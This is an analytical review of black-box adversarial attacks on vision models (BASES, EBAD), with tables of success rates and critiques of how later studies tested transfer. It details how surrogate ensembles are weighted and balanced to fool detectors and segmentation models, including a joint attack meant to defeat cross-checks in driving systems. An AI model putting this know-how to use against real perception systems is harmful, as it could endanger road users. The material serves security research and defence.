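The attack stops as soon as any query succeeds. Suppose there are two surrogates, and with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 the victim's score for the target label is 0.20. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lower the score to 0.12, and weights of 0.4 and 0.6 raise it to 0.31, so the search keeps 0.4 and 0.6. It then shifts the weights further in the same direction, to 0.3 and 0.7. The score rises to 0.55 and the victim outputs the target label, so the attack ends after four queries.

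A full pass over N surrogates takes 1 + 2N queries, one to start and two per weight. That makes 5 queries for 2 surrogates and 41 for 20.

### Why few dimensions mean few queries

A search over the pixels of a 224 by 224 image has to work out how to change 150,528 colour values using only the victim's scores. BASES gets the directions of change from the surrogates' gradients and queries the victim only to compare different weightings of the surrogates. With 20 surrogates, it has 20 weights to adjust.

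Strictly, it leaves 19 numbers to find, because only the proportions of the weights matter. The gradient step uses only the sign of the gradient, so doubling every weight produces the same perturbation. With two surrogates, the only number to find is the ratio of their weights, and changing either weight changes that ratio.

BASES can only find perturbations that some mix of its surrogates would produce. If none of those perturbations fools the victim, more queries won't help. Square Attack starts from a much less effective perturbation, but its squares can build up almost any pattern of +ε and −ε, so the choice of surrogates doesn't limit it.

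### Results on classifiers

With 20 surrogates, BASES made three ImageNet classifiers (VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50) output the chosen label for 95.9% to 99.7% of images, using 1.8 to 3.0 queries on average. On VGG-19, the first perturbation, which weighted the surrogates equally, succeeded on 54% of images, and searching over the weights raised this to 96%. On DenseNet-121, the first perturbation succeeded on 75.5%.

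These averages are so low that the search can hardly have explored its 20 weights. If attacks on VGG-19 took 3.0 queries on average, the images that failed at first took about 5.6, enough to adjust two or three weights. A diverse ensemble evidently accounts for most of the attack's success. Each new setting also tries a slightly different perturbation, so random changes to the weights might have produced some of the later successes without using the scores.

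In the paper's version for victims that return only a label, the attacker runs the search against another model that returns scores, records the weight settings the search goes through, and tries them one after another on the victim.

Cai and colleagues also attacked Google's Cloud Vision service. BASES changed the answer on 91% of images with 2.9 queries on average, while TREMBA, an earlier attack that also combines surrogates with queries, needed about eight. The attack was untargeted and aimed at the labels the service gives to whole images, so the result doesn't show whether the service's object detector is vulnerable.

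Other groups have since tested BASES on classifiers. Zheng and colleagues found that combining surrogates with queries was the most promising approach among attacks that use a model's output scores. They listed BASES among the attacks that needed the fewest queries and the smallest perturbations, but ranked MCG, which also combines surrogates with queries, first overall.

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, gave the untargeted version of BASES a harder test, with ε = 4, ten surrogates and 5,000 ImageNet images. It fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 81.1% of images, but an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 2.8%. The rate was 1.3% on Swin-L, a large transformer with a more elaborate form of adversarial training.

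In another set of runs, where BASES started from higher success rates, doubling the query budget raised them only from 99.56% to 99.66% on the ordinary model and from 13.76% to 14.05% on the adversarially trained one. Such small gains would be expected if the surrogates limited the success rate.

When Djilani and colleagues used adversarially trained surrogates, including a smaller relative of Swin-L, the success rate of BASES rose from 1.3% to 12.6% on Swin-L but fell from 81.1% to 17.9% on the ordinary ResNet-50. An attacker therefore has to guess roughly how the victim was trained for the search over weights to be effective. Square Attack, which needs no surrogates, did better than the original ten-surrogate BASES on both protected models, succeeding 16.1% of the time on the protected ResNet-50 and 8.7% on Swin-L.

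### The cost per query, and detectors

BASES needs a varied collection of models trained for the same task as the victim. These are easy to download for ImageNet labels or common street objects, but may not exist for a specialised system. BASES also runs a complete white-box attack on all of these models before every query. The paper reports 2.4 seconds per query with 4 surrogates, 9.6 with 10 and 18 with 20. With 20 surrogates, three queries take almost a minute and a full pass of 41 queries takes about 12 minutes. This is acceptable for attacking a chosen photograph, but too slow for live video.

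In a supplement to the paper, Cai and colleagues extended BASES to object detectors, using ensembles of two to five surrogate models to try to make them miss stop signs.

In 2023, Cai and colleagues tested the equivalent of BASES in targeted attacks on detectors, with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates, a budget of five queries and ε = 10. On Pascal VOC, searching over the weights raised the average targeted success rate on five victim models from 9.8% to 24.2%. The context-aware attack averaged 27.2% on the same models, although it used the victim's outputs only to decide when to stop.

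BASES lost most of its advantage because equal weights are a poor starting point for detectors, whose losses differ far more in size than those of classifiers. A few small changes to the weights cannot correct this, so the 2023 attack added a step that balances them before the first query.

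## 2023: one perturbed image against a detector and a segmentation model

In 2023, Cai and colleagues published EBAD ("ensemble-based blackbox attacks on dense prediction"), which balances the surrogates' losses before the first query and then runs the same search as BASES. They attacked detectors and segmentation models separately, then tried to fool one of each with a single perturbed image.

### Why adding detector losses fails

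Nearly all image classifiers train with cross-entropy loss, so an attacker can add up the losses of several classifiers and each will contribute a similar amount. Detector losses differ much more in both their terms and their size. When Cai and colleagues measured the targeted losses of five detectors on 500 Pascal VOC photographs, YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's.

In a plain sum of the two, YOLOv3 therefore determines how almost every pixel changes. Suppose that for one colour value the gradient of YOLOv3's loss is −3 and that of Faster R-CNN's loss is +0.1. The sum is −2.9, and since the gradient step uses only the sign, the value changes exactly as it would without Faster R-CNN. At ε = 10, a perturbation made this way caused YOLOv3 to give the chosen object its false label on 91.5% of images, but Faster R-CNN did so on only 27.9%.

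EBAD's remedy is to compute a weight for each of the N surrogates from its loss on the clean image, measured against the false output the attacker wants:

αᵢ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / (N · Lᵢ)

With losses of 60 for YOLOv3 and 1 for Faster R-CNN, the sum is 61. YOLOv3's weight is 61 / (2 × 60), or about 0.51, and Faster R-CNN's is 61 / (2 × 1), or 30.5. Each weighted loss is then 30.5, so both contribute equally and the total is still 61. In the example above, the weighted gradients are about −1.5 and +3.05, which have a positive sum, so this colour value now moves in the direction set by Faster R-CNN's gradient.

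EBAD's first attack step is the same as if it summed the logarithms of the losses, as the 2020 multi-task generator did. Later steps differ because the logarithm keeps rescaling each loss as it changes, while EBAD computes its weights once, after which only the search can change them.

The rule equalizes the losses but not necessarily the gradients, since a model can have a large loss that barely changes when the image changes slightly. In their 2020 attack on depth estimation and segmentation, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues divided by the size of the gradients instead. The EBAD paper doesn't compare the two approaches.

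It criticises the fixed ratio in the group's own context-aware attack, which gave Faster R-CNN four times the weight of YOLOv3. Cai and colleagues wrote in the 2021 paper that they had chosen the weights to balance the losses. If the losses differ by a factor of 60, a ratio of four still leaves YOLOv3's term 15 times as large as Faster R-CNN's.

### Adjusting the weights with queries

The balanced weights depend only on the surrogates, the image and the target. EBAD adapts them to a particular victim by using them as the starting point for the one-weight-at-a-time search from *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*. The budget in the main detector tests is five queries, enough for one pass over two weights.

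The search raises or lowers a weight by a step γ. The paper writes the same γ for every weight and doesn't give its value. If γ really is the same for all weights, a step of 0.1 would change a weight of 0.51 by about 20% but a weight of 30.5 by only 0.3%, which would hardly alter the perturbation. Multiplying each weight by a factor would work better.

It is harder to explain how the attacker learns the victim's loss. For each surrogate, EBAD uses the training loss, which requires the raw candidates and, in a two-stage detector, the proposals. An outside attacker sees only the victim's final boxes. The paper defines the victim's loss as a function of the victim's output but doesn't explain how to compute it from a short list of boxes. An attacker could substitute the highest score for the target label near the chosen object, for example, but this would give no guidance until that label appeared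 in the list. The problem is smaller for segmentation, because even a bare label map shows how many pixels have taken the target label, and that number can rise gradually.

Other researchers have been reluctant to call the attack fully black-box. Yahn (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, groups EBAD with attacks that work on the victim model rather than on surrogates. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, call EBAD's setting "grey-box", meaning the attacker has partial knowledge of the victim, but also list it with the black-box attacks that use several surrogates.

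### Results on detectors

Cai and colleagues followed the set-up of the context-aware attack, with 500 images from each dataset and the same two surrogates, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. The table shows the targeted success rate, in per cent, on Pascal VOC at ε = 10. The last row is from a separate test of ensemble sizes.

| Attack | Queries | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox | FreeAnchor | DETR | Average |
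|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Search only (as in BASES) | Up to 5 | 24.3 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 31.0 | 15.4 | 24.2 |
| Balancing only | 0 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 27.2 | 36.0 | 12.2 | 27.9 |
| Balancing and search (EBAD) | Up to 5 | 53.2 | 56.6 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 29.0 | 48.7 |
| Context-aware attack | Up to 6 | 22.6 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 39.2 | 20.2 | 27.2 |
| Faster R-CNN as the only surrogate | 0 | 31.3 | 31.2 | 29.8 | 40.4 | 10.6 | 28.7 |

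The full attack succeeded about five times as often as the plain sum. (The paper's introduction gives the range of success rates as 29 to 53%, but the results table goes up to 57.4%.) Larger perturbations raised the average success rate to 67.3% at ε = 20 and 76.1% at ε = 30. On COCO, which has 80 classes to Pascal VOC's 20, the averages for the three perturbation budgets were 30.6%, 49.7% and 57.6%.

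Balancing alone nearly tripled the success rate of the plain sum, but Faster R-CNN on its own did just as well as the balanced pair (last row). Adding YOLOv3 in a plain sum made the attack much worse than leaving it out, and balancing made up for that loss. The pair did better than Faster R-CNN alone only with queries, by 20 points.

A comparison in the supplement supports this. The group's 2022 zero-query attack used only Faster R-CNN, and its labels also had to pass a context check. It averaged 49.6% on RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox at ε = 20. On the same three models, the balanced pair averaged 45.4% without queries and 69.8% with them.

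### What the queries contribute

Cai and colleagues attribute the gain from queries to better weights for each victim model. Most of the improvement came in the first two queries, and improvement slowed as the number of queries approached ten.

Success rose on both surrogates, from 71.1% to 86.0% on Faster R-CNN and from 85.7% to 96.9% on YOLOv3. Moving weight from one surrogate to the other should raise success on one and lower it on the other, so something else seems to contribute as well. One possible reason is that five attempts give five chances to succeed. Another is extra computation, since each new perturbation may start from the previous one, which would give later attempts the benefit of many more gradient steps. The paper doesn't say whether it does or starts from scratch.

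Two small experiments would separate these explanations. One would change the balanced weights at random instead of using the victim's feedback, and the other would run a single attack with the same total number of gradient steps. The paper includes neither, so the share of the 20-point gain due to feedback is unknown.

The table's figures for the context-aware attack match those in the 2021 paper exactly, so Cai and colleagues evidently copied them instead of rerunning the attack. The comparison is also uneven because the older attack needs less information from the victim. Winter and colleagues add that ε is a strict limit in EBAD but only limits each step in the context-aware attack. The 2021 paper does use ε for the step size, though it also reports a maximum total change of 10, 20 or 30. If Winter and colleagues are right, the older attack had a larger budget and still did worse, so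 EBAD's real lead would be greater than the table shows. With 500 images, sampling error is about four points either way, far less than the 21.5-point gap between the two averages.

### More surrogates, and different ones

Cai and colleagues then added surrogates one at a time, keeping ε at 10 and the budget at five queries.

| Surrogates | Average on the five victims | DETR |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 28.7% | 10.6% |
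| + YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 29.0% |
| + FCOS | 57.4% | 38.0% |
| + Grid R-CNN | 66.3% | 49.6% |
| + SSD | 67.7% | 53.2% |

Going from two surrogates to five raised the average as much as doubling ε did with two surrogates, so downloading three more models is the better choice for an attacker who wants a faint perturbation.

Adding SSD as the fifth surrogate helped little. More surrogates may stop helping at about that number, or SSD may be a poor surrogate for these victims. The surrogates were always added in the same order, so the test can't separate these explanations. The search also covered less of the larger ensembles. A full pass over five weights takes 11 queries, so with five queries it could test changes to only two of them.

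DETR, the only transformer among the victims, was the hardest to fool at every ensemble size, but using a related surrogate helped. When Cai and colleagues replaced the surrogate YOLOv3 with Deformable DETR at ε = 20, the success rate on DETR rose from 48.0% to 56.0%, and the average over all five victims rose from 67.3% to 71.7%. The imbalance of losses was, if anything, worse in this pair, with the plain sum of losses succeeding on 69.5% of images for Deformable DETR and 8.5% for Faster R-CNN. Winter and colleagues later found that attacks on detectors, including EBAD, transfer poorly to newer transformer models.

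### Ten queries against ATSS

EBAD can also make objects vanish. The attack that brought ATSS's mAP to 0.00 with ten queries was a vanishing attack that used all five surrogates. GARSDC had needed an average of 1,837 queries to reach 0.04.

Details of the set-up are unlikely to reverse such a large difference in queries, but the comparison is rough. The paper doesn't give ε or the number of images for this test, and the GARSDC and PRFA figures come from earlier publications. FCOS, one of the five surrogates, is also closely related to ATSS. The table has no result for the first perturbation before any adjustment, so the surrogates alone may have brought the mAP close to zero.

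Cai and colleagues also write that their perturbations "remain imperceptible", unlike those of PRFA and GARSDC. The two older attacks used an ε of about 13, and EBAD's main tests used 10, 20 and 30, so the size of ε can't explain the difference. The pattern is a more likely explanation, because large squares of uniform colour stand out more than fine texture with the same maximum change.

### Untargeted attacks on segmentation

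For segmentation, the surrogates were up to six models trained with cross-entropy, all with a 50-layer ResNet backbone: FCN, UPerNet, PSANet, GCNet, ANN and EncNet. Their losses have similar sizes, so balancing them matters much less here. The victims were PSPNet and DeepLabV3, each tested with a 50-layer and a 101-layer ResNet backbone, and neither was in the ensemble. The perturbation was limited to ε = 8 and the attack to 20 queries.

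The table gives PSPNet's mIoU after untargeted attacks. The dynamic scale attack, which randomly resizes the image as it runs, used DeepLabV3 with a 50-layer backbone as its only surrogate.

| Attack | Queries | Cityscapes, ResNet-50 | Cityscapes, ResNet-101 | Pascal VOC, ResNet-50 | Pascal VOC, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.9 | 78.3 | 76.8 | 78.5 |
| Dynamic scale | 0 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
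| Six surrogates | 0 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 24.3 |
| Six surrogates, with search | 20 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 18.1 |

On Cityscapes, the ensemble with queries did the most damage to both versions of PSPNet and to the DeepLabV3 with a 101-layer backbone. Most of the drop came in the first three or four queries. But even the weaker attacks ruined these models, since a driving system with an mIoU of 8 is no more usable than one with an mIoU of 1.6.

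Pascal VOC is more informative because the 101-layer victims kept some accuracy. The older attack, dynamic scale, lowered their accuracy more. With one surrogate and no queries, it left PSPNet at 12.3 mIoU and DeepLabV3 at 13.6. The newer attack used six surrogates and 20 queries and left them at 18.1 and 17.6. The supplement highlights a 27 to 29% improvement over dynamic scale on the 50-layer victims, or about 0.6 points of mIoU, but doesn't mention that the newer attack did four to six points worse on the 101-layer ones. An attacker could combine the two ideas by resizing the image at random while attacking an ensemble, but the paper doesn't test this.

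The usual explanation for the weak result is that the surrogates' backbones differ from the victim's. Cai and colleagues tested this by giving the surrogates 101-layer backbones and changing nothing else. With six surrogates and 20 queries, PSPNet's mIoU on Pascal VOC fell from 18.1 to 4.0, and DeepLabV3's from 17.6 to 3.3. Without queries, one surrogate with the matching backbone reduced PSPNet's mIoU to 24.8, about the same as six surrogates with a different backbone (24.3).

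The benefit of an ensemble also depends on the single model used for comparison. The main results use a plain attack, without queries, from PSPNet with a 50-layer backbone, which leaves the 101-layer PSPNet at 24.2 on Cityscapes. According to the supplement, attacks without queries leave the same target at 6.9 from FCN alone and at 8.3 from FCN and UPerNet together. As with detectors, the second surrogate did not strengthen the attack until the attacker used queries.

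### Choosing the wrong label

In the targeted tests, the attack had to relabel the largest region in each street scene, usually road or building. To choose the false label, Cai and colleagues found the class to which a surrogate model gave the lowest probability at each pixel of the region, then used the most common of these classes. In one example, where the attack had to relabel road as building, the first perturbation converted 63.06% of the region's pixels, and this rose to 99.98% after 20 queries.

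The table gives the average pixel success ratio on Cityscapes at ε = 8. It includes victim models with two more backbones, ResNeSt-101 (a modified ResNet) and MobileNetV2 (a small network for phones).

| Victim | FCN only, no queries | Five surrogates, no queries | Five surrogates, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 39.2% | 52.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 35.0% | 51.8% | 89.0% |
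| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 10.2% | 23.9% | 69.1% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 7.6% | 16.1% | 69.7% |
| PSPNet, ResNeSt-101 | 2.7% | 8.3% | 60.4% |
| FCN, ResNeSt-101 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 34.6% |
| FCN, MobileNetV2 | 33.3% | 38.9% | 53.1% |
| PSPNet, MobileNetV2 | 4.0% | 7.8% | 30.2% |

(The introduction gives the upper end of EBAD's range as 95%, but no result in the tables exceeds 92.9%.)

These results are the paper's most convincing evidence that queries help. Transfer alone seldom made a segmentation model with a different backbone predict a chosen label, however many surrogates were used. Without queries, adding a third surrogate slightly lowered success on all four main victims. Twenty queries raised success on PSPNet with ResNeSt-101 from 8.3% to 60.4%. A gain that large is hard to attribute to luck among 20 similar attempts, although extra gradient steps could explain part of it.

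The backbone remains the main obstacle to transfer, but a shared architecture can also help. With FCN as the only surrogate, the attack relabelled 33.3% of pixels on an FCN with a MobileNetV2 backbone but only 4.0% on a PSPNet with the same backbone. The shared architecture didn't help when the backbone was ResNeSt-101. There, FCN was as hard to fool as PSPNet without queries and harder to fool with queries.

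### The joint experiment

Each of these attacks targets a single model. A car or robot may pass the same camera image to a detector and a segmentation model, and its designer might compare the two outputs as a check. If an attack makes the detector label a car as a traffic light but the segmentation model still labels it as a car, the system could detect the conflict. An attacker would therefore want both models to make the same mistake.

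Cai and colleagues tried this on 500 Cityscapes images, with RetinaNet as the victim detector and PSPNet with a 50-layer backbone as the victim segmentation model. The surrogates were two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and two segmentation models, FCN and UPerNet. The attack adds up four weighted losses, each measuring how far a surrogate's output is from a target. For the detectors, the target is a list of objects in which the chosen object has the false label. For the segmentation models, it is a label map in which the object's region has that label. Balancing the weights makes each model contribute a quarter of the total loss at the start, so each task contributes half.

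The false label must correspond to a class in both kinds of model. The detectors predict COCO's 80 classes and the segmentation models predict 19 Cityscapes classes. Only eight names appear in both lists: person, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle and traffic light. Two of the published examples use only these shared classes, changing a car to a traffic light and a bicycle to a train. A third, in Cai's dissertation *Learning to Attack, Protect, and Enhance Deep Networks* (2024), changes a pedestrian to a "potted plant", which is not a Cityscapes class. The segmentation target was presumably a similar class, such as vegetation. The paper doesn't explain how labels were matched or targets chosen.

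Cai and colleagues ran the attack with three sets of surrogates:

- **Detectors only.** Success on RetinaNet rose with queries, while few of PSPNet's pixels took the false label.
- **Segmentation models only.** The reverse happened, and success on RetinaNet stayed close to zero.
- **All four.** At ε = 10, success reached 60 to 70% on both victims, close to what the specialised ensembles had achieved on their own tasks. At ε = 20, it passed 80% on both.

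These figures are approximate because the results appear only as curves over ten queries. The vertical axis of the mixed ensemble's plot starts at 40%, which suggests that the first perturbation already reached about that level on both victims.

Surprisingly, the attack on each task still worked about as well as before when the second was added, even though the total change had to stay within the same ε. Xie and colleagues also fooled detectors and segmentation models together in 2017, but they added up separate perturbations, and the sum was larger than each one alone. Apparently, ε = 10 left enough room for both goals. Both also concerned the same object and the same false label, which may have made them easier to combine than two unrelated goals.

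### What the joint result rests on

The mixed ensemble contained surrogates for both tasks, so the perturbation only had to transfer within each task, from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 to another detector and from FCN and UPerNet to another segmentation model. The experiment shows that one perturbation can do both. An attacker who doesn't know that a system also runs a depth model, for example, would have no surrogate for it, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that model to fail.

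Cai and colleagues used the two single-task ensembles to test transfer across tasks, and concluded that adversarial examples for detection generally do not transfer to segmentation, or the reverse. Their measurements support a narrower claim, that they found no sign of a chosen error transferring, because they counted how often the other model gave the chosen label, not how much accuracy it lost. A perturbation that made PSPNet mislabel the whole image would have scored close to zero if the wrong labels were not "traffic light". Their results are therefore compatible with the earlier ones from Dense Adversary Generation and dispersion reduction, which both lowered accuracy across tasks.

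Both victims were also favourable choices for the attack. PSPNet had the same type and depth of backbone as FCN and UPerNet, and the same training data. In the targeted tests above, that match made a difference of more than 20 points even with five surrogates and 20 queries. RetinaNet was trained on COCO, like its two surrogates. The paper doesn't name the detectors' backbones, though both RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN commonly use ResNet-50. According to the code page, surrogates and victims came from the same two public toolboxes, MMDetection and MMSegmentation, so they probably also prepared images and trained models in similar ways. A company's own models, trained on its own photographs, would be harder to attack, and so would a DETR paired with a 101-layer PSPNet, but the experiment can't show how much harder because it had only one victim per task.

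The success rate for RetinaNet is also a share of images, while the rate for PSPNet is an average share of pixels, which could come from nearly complete success on some images and failure on others. The paper doesn't report how often both models failed on the same image, which is what matters to a system that compares them. For example, if the attack fooled PSPNet completely on 65 of 100 images and not at all on the other 35, and also fooled RetinaNet on 65, it could have fooled both models on anywhere from 30 to 65 images.

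The attack also computes a new perturbation for every image, and Cai and colleagues didn't try adding one image's perturbation to another.

### Counting queries and time

The paper doesn't say how it counts queries when attacking two models. Each new perturbation has to go to both, so ten steps on the horizontal axis could mean ten queries or twenty. If one service runs both models on every upload, ten uploads would be enough for those ten steps.

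It also leaves unclear how the search handled feedback from two victims. The formula for choosing the weights contains only one victim loss. When a change of weights helps against RetinaNet but hurts against PSPNet, the attacker needs a rule for trading off the two. Adding the two losses could bring back the imbalance that the first step removed on the surrogates.

In their segmentation results, Cai and colleagues label the first, unadjusted perturbation as zero queries, although an attacker must send it to the model before improving on it. A budget of 20 queries in the single-victim tests may therefore mean 21 perturbed images, plus the clean one.

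Computing time is the more practical limit. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, each query against a detector took 0.5 seconds with two surrogates and 1 second with five, for an image of 375 by 500 pixels. Each query against a segmentation model took 2.5 seconds with two surrogates and 5.5 with five, for a street scene of 512 by 1,024 pixels. A full run of 20 segmentation queries with five surrogates therefore took almost two minutes. The paper gives no time for the joint attack. If the detection and segmentation times add up, two surrogates of each kind would need at least 3 seconds per attempt, or half a minute for ten.

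The code page also shows attacks on video that make the detector miss jets and label cars as cows. Cai and colleagues attacked each frame separately, using five surrogate models against RetinaNet. At one second per query and up to five queries per frame, one second of footage at 30 frames per second could take two and a half minutes to prepare.

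## 2024 to 2026: how far the attacks transfer when others test them

Cai and colleagues measured EBAD's success rates on models they chose themselves. In a 2024 survey, revised in 2025, Nguyen and colleagues ran the published code on other detectors, and the effects looked much smaller. When the surrogate and victim were different detectors, the victim lost 4 to 11% of its mAP on average. Yet in a 2026 test, a simpler attack removed more than 90% of another model's mAP, even when that model did a different task. The gap between these results seems to come mostly from what each attack was designed to do, and partly from how similar the models' backbones were.

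### 49 pairs of detectors

Nguyen and colleagues used public detectors trained on COCO, with ε = 10 and at most ten queries. They report losses as a percentage of the clean score, so a fall in mAP from 50 to 45 counts as 10%. They paired each of seven detectors, as the only surrogate, with each of the seven as the victim, and tested all 49 pairs on the same 500 images. In seven of the pairs, the surrogate and the victim are the same model, so the attacker has the victim's weights.

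The table gives the percentage of mAP lost. GLIP is a newer detector that learns from images paired with text, and Swin-T is its transformer backbone.

| Victim | Attack from the same model | Average over the six other surrogates | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 27.4 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
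| YOLOv3, DarkNet-53 | 22.8 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNetV2 | 43.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| GLIP, Swin-T | 14.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

The noise figures come from a separate run on 5,000 images, using random noise at the same ε. Averaged over the seven victims, perturbations from other detectors reduced mAP by 7.1%. Noise, which requires no surrogate, reduced it by 4.3%, more than half as much.

Perturbations transferred slightly better between detectors that shared a backbone. The four ResNet-50 detectors lost 9.9% on average to one another's perturbations and 7.9% to those from the other three models. Most of that difference comes from RetinaNet, which lost 19.1% to a perturbation from Faster R-CNN. Sharing a backbone with DETR did not help the attacker.

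A model's vulnerability to attackers who have its weights is a poor predictor of its vulnerability to attackers who don't. For example, YOLOv3 with MobileNetV2 was the most vulnerable to perturbations computed from its own gradients but the least vulnerable to perturbations made using other models.

### Detectors the attacker never queried

In a larger test, Nguyen and colleagues let EBAD query RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, then tested the finished images on other detectors without further queries. They mention 26 unseen detectors, but the published results cover 23, including a few that had been used as surrogates or as the queried victim.

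They tried three sets of surrogates: Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, the same two plus FCOS and SSD, and YOLOv3 with GLIP. The table shows the percentage of mAP lost by a selection of detectors outside all three sets. RTMDet is a recent one-stage detector, and Grounding DINO, like GLIP, combines images and text.

| Victim | Noise | Two surrogates | Four surrogates | YOLOv3 and GLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
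| Libra R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 5.2 | 19.8 | 27.6 | 12.1 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 | 12.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 | 12.2 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNetV2 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| RTMDet-X | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 2.9 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Nineteen detectors were not used as surrogates in either the two-surrogate or the four-surrogate attack. On average, they lost 4.0% of their mAP to noise, 10.2% to the attack with two surrogates and 15.1% to the attack with four. Using more surrogates made the attack more effective, but the detectors kept most of their accuracy even against four.

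Newer detectors lost less. Grounding DINO's losses stayed below 10%, but with four surrogates, one version of RTMDet lost 12.3% and one version of GLIP lost 13.6%, even though Nguyen and colleagues describe the losses of all three models as "all below 10%". The newer models also lost less to plain noise, so part of their advantage is unrelated to transfer.

The newer models may also have done well because the four surrogates were all older convolutional designs. The surrogate set that included GLIP, which is related to Grounding DINO, partly tests this. It lowered Grounding DINO's score by one or two points more than the surrogates Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 did, but by less than the four older surrogates did. Including a related surrogate was therefore not enough to break the newer models, at least with this attack.

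mAP fell by the largest percentage on small objects, those covering less than 32 by 32 pixels. When the attack used two surrogates, Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 lost 27.2% of its mAP on small objects and 13.5% on large ones, while Grounding DINO with Swin-B lost 11.9% and 1.5%. These percentages exaggerate the contrast if a detector starts from a lower score on small objects, because a fall of 5 points is 25% of 20 but only 10% of 50. The noise test has no breakdown by size, so it can't rule out that small objects are more sensitive to any disturbance.

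### Why the 2023 success rates were so much higher

The low mAP losses may be compatible with EBAD's high success rates from 2023. Those rates counted false labels on one chosen object per image, and mislabeling one object can leave mAP almost unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues point out that not all attacks aim to lower mAP. They left out success rates because each paper defines them differently, so they don't report how often EBAD produced its false label.

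Their own figures support this explanation. When the attacker had the victim's weights and ten steps, EBAD lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by 22.4% and YOLOv3's by 22.0%. TOG, an untargeted attack, lowered them by 55.6% and 60.2% at the same ε. The budget of 10 therefore allows far more damage than EBAD caused. In 2023, EBAD had reached its targeted goal on most images when these two types of model were the surrogates, and a vanishing version had reduced ATSS's mAP to zero.

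The number of surrogates also matters. In the 2023 paper, targeted success more than doubled when the ensemble grew from one surrogate to five. The 49-pair test used only one surrogate, so EBAD's search had no relative weights to adjust.

The effect of queries is harder to judge. In 2023, five queries added about 20 points of targeted success with two surrogates, whereas the 2024 tests on unseen detectors used none. But Nguyen and colleagues also found that ten queries did no better than one when Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 were both the surrogates and the victims. Faster R-CNN lost 23.6% after one query and 22.6% after ten, and YOLOv3 lost 19.7% both times. The attacker already had both models' gradients, so the queries could add little.

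Nguyen and colleagues suggest a different reason. They noticed that the average change per value started at the full 10 and shrank to about 5 after several gradient steps. Their distortion measurements don't fit this well. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as an image moves further from the original, was slightly lower after ten queries than after one on both victims, so the later perturbations were, if anything, larger.

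A likelier reason is that extra queries improve the one false label the attack targets, which has little effect on mAP. The 2021 context-aware attack is consistent with this explanation. Each of its later attempts tries to relabel another object, and Faster R-CNN's loss grew from 6.4% after one query to 16.7% after ten. Testing this guess would require recording the false labels and the mAP on the same images.

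Differences in model weights may also have contributed. Maintainers of public toolboxes sometimes replace the trained weights, so two papers can attack different versions of "Faster R-CNN". Nobody has measured how much that matters here.

### From a detector to an instance segmentation model

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) published a fuller transfer matrix in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, while testing a defence that compares two models' outputs. They used six detectors and five instance segmentation models, all fine-tuned on BDD100k, a dataset of driving scenes. For each model, they computed untargeted perturbations on 1,000 images, using 40 steps of projected gradient descent and ε = 16. They then tested the perturbations on the other ten models, without using any queries to refine them.

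The table gives mAP for eight of the victims under perturbations from three of the surrogates. PVT is another transformer backbone. Mask2Former is a segmentation model that, like DETR, uses a transformer to produce its output.

| Victim | Clean | From Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | From Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | From Faster R-CNN, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 | 8.8 | 18.4 |
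| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 17.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 | 14.5 | 18.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 | 20.7 | 1.5 |
| RetinaNet, PVT | 29.8 | 12.8 | 18.2 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 10.1 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 20.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 10.3 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 21.0 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 7.1 |

A perturbation made on Faster R-CNN cut the mAP of Mask R-CNN with the same backbone from 19.8 to 1.5, but cut that of Faster R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone only from 31.8 to 17.0. Changing the backbone weakened the attack more than changing the task did, as Xie and colleagues had found in 2017. Mask2Former fell only to 9.4. Chen and colleagues call its performance poor because it produces many false positives even on clean images, although its clean mAP is the highest of the five segmentation models.

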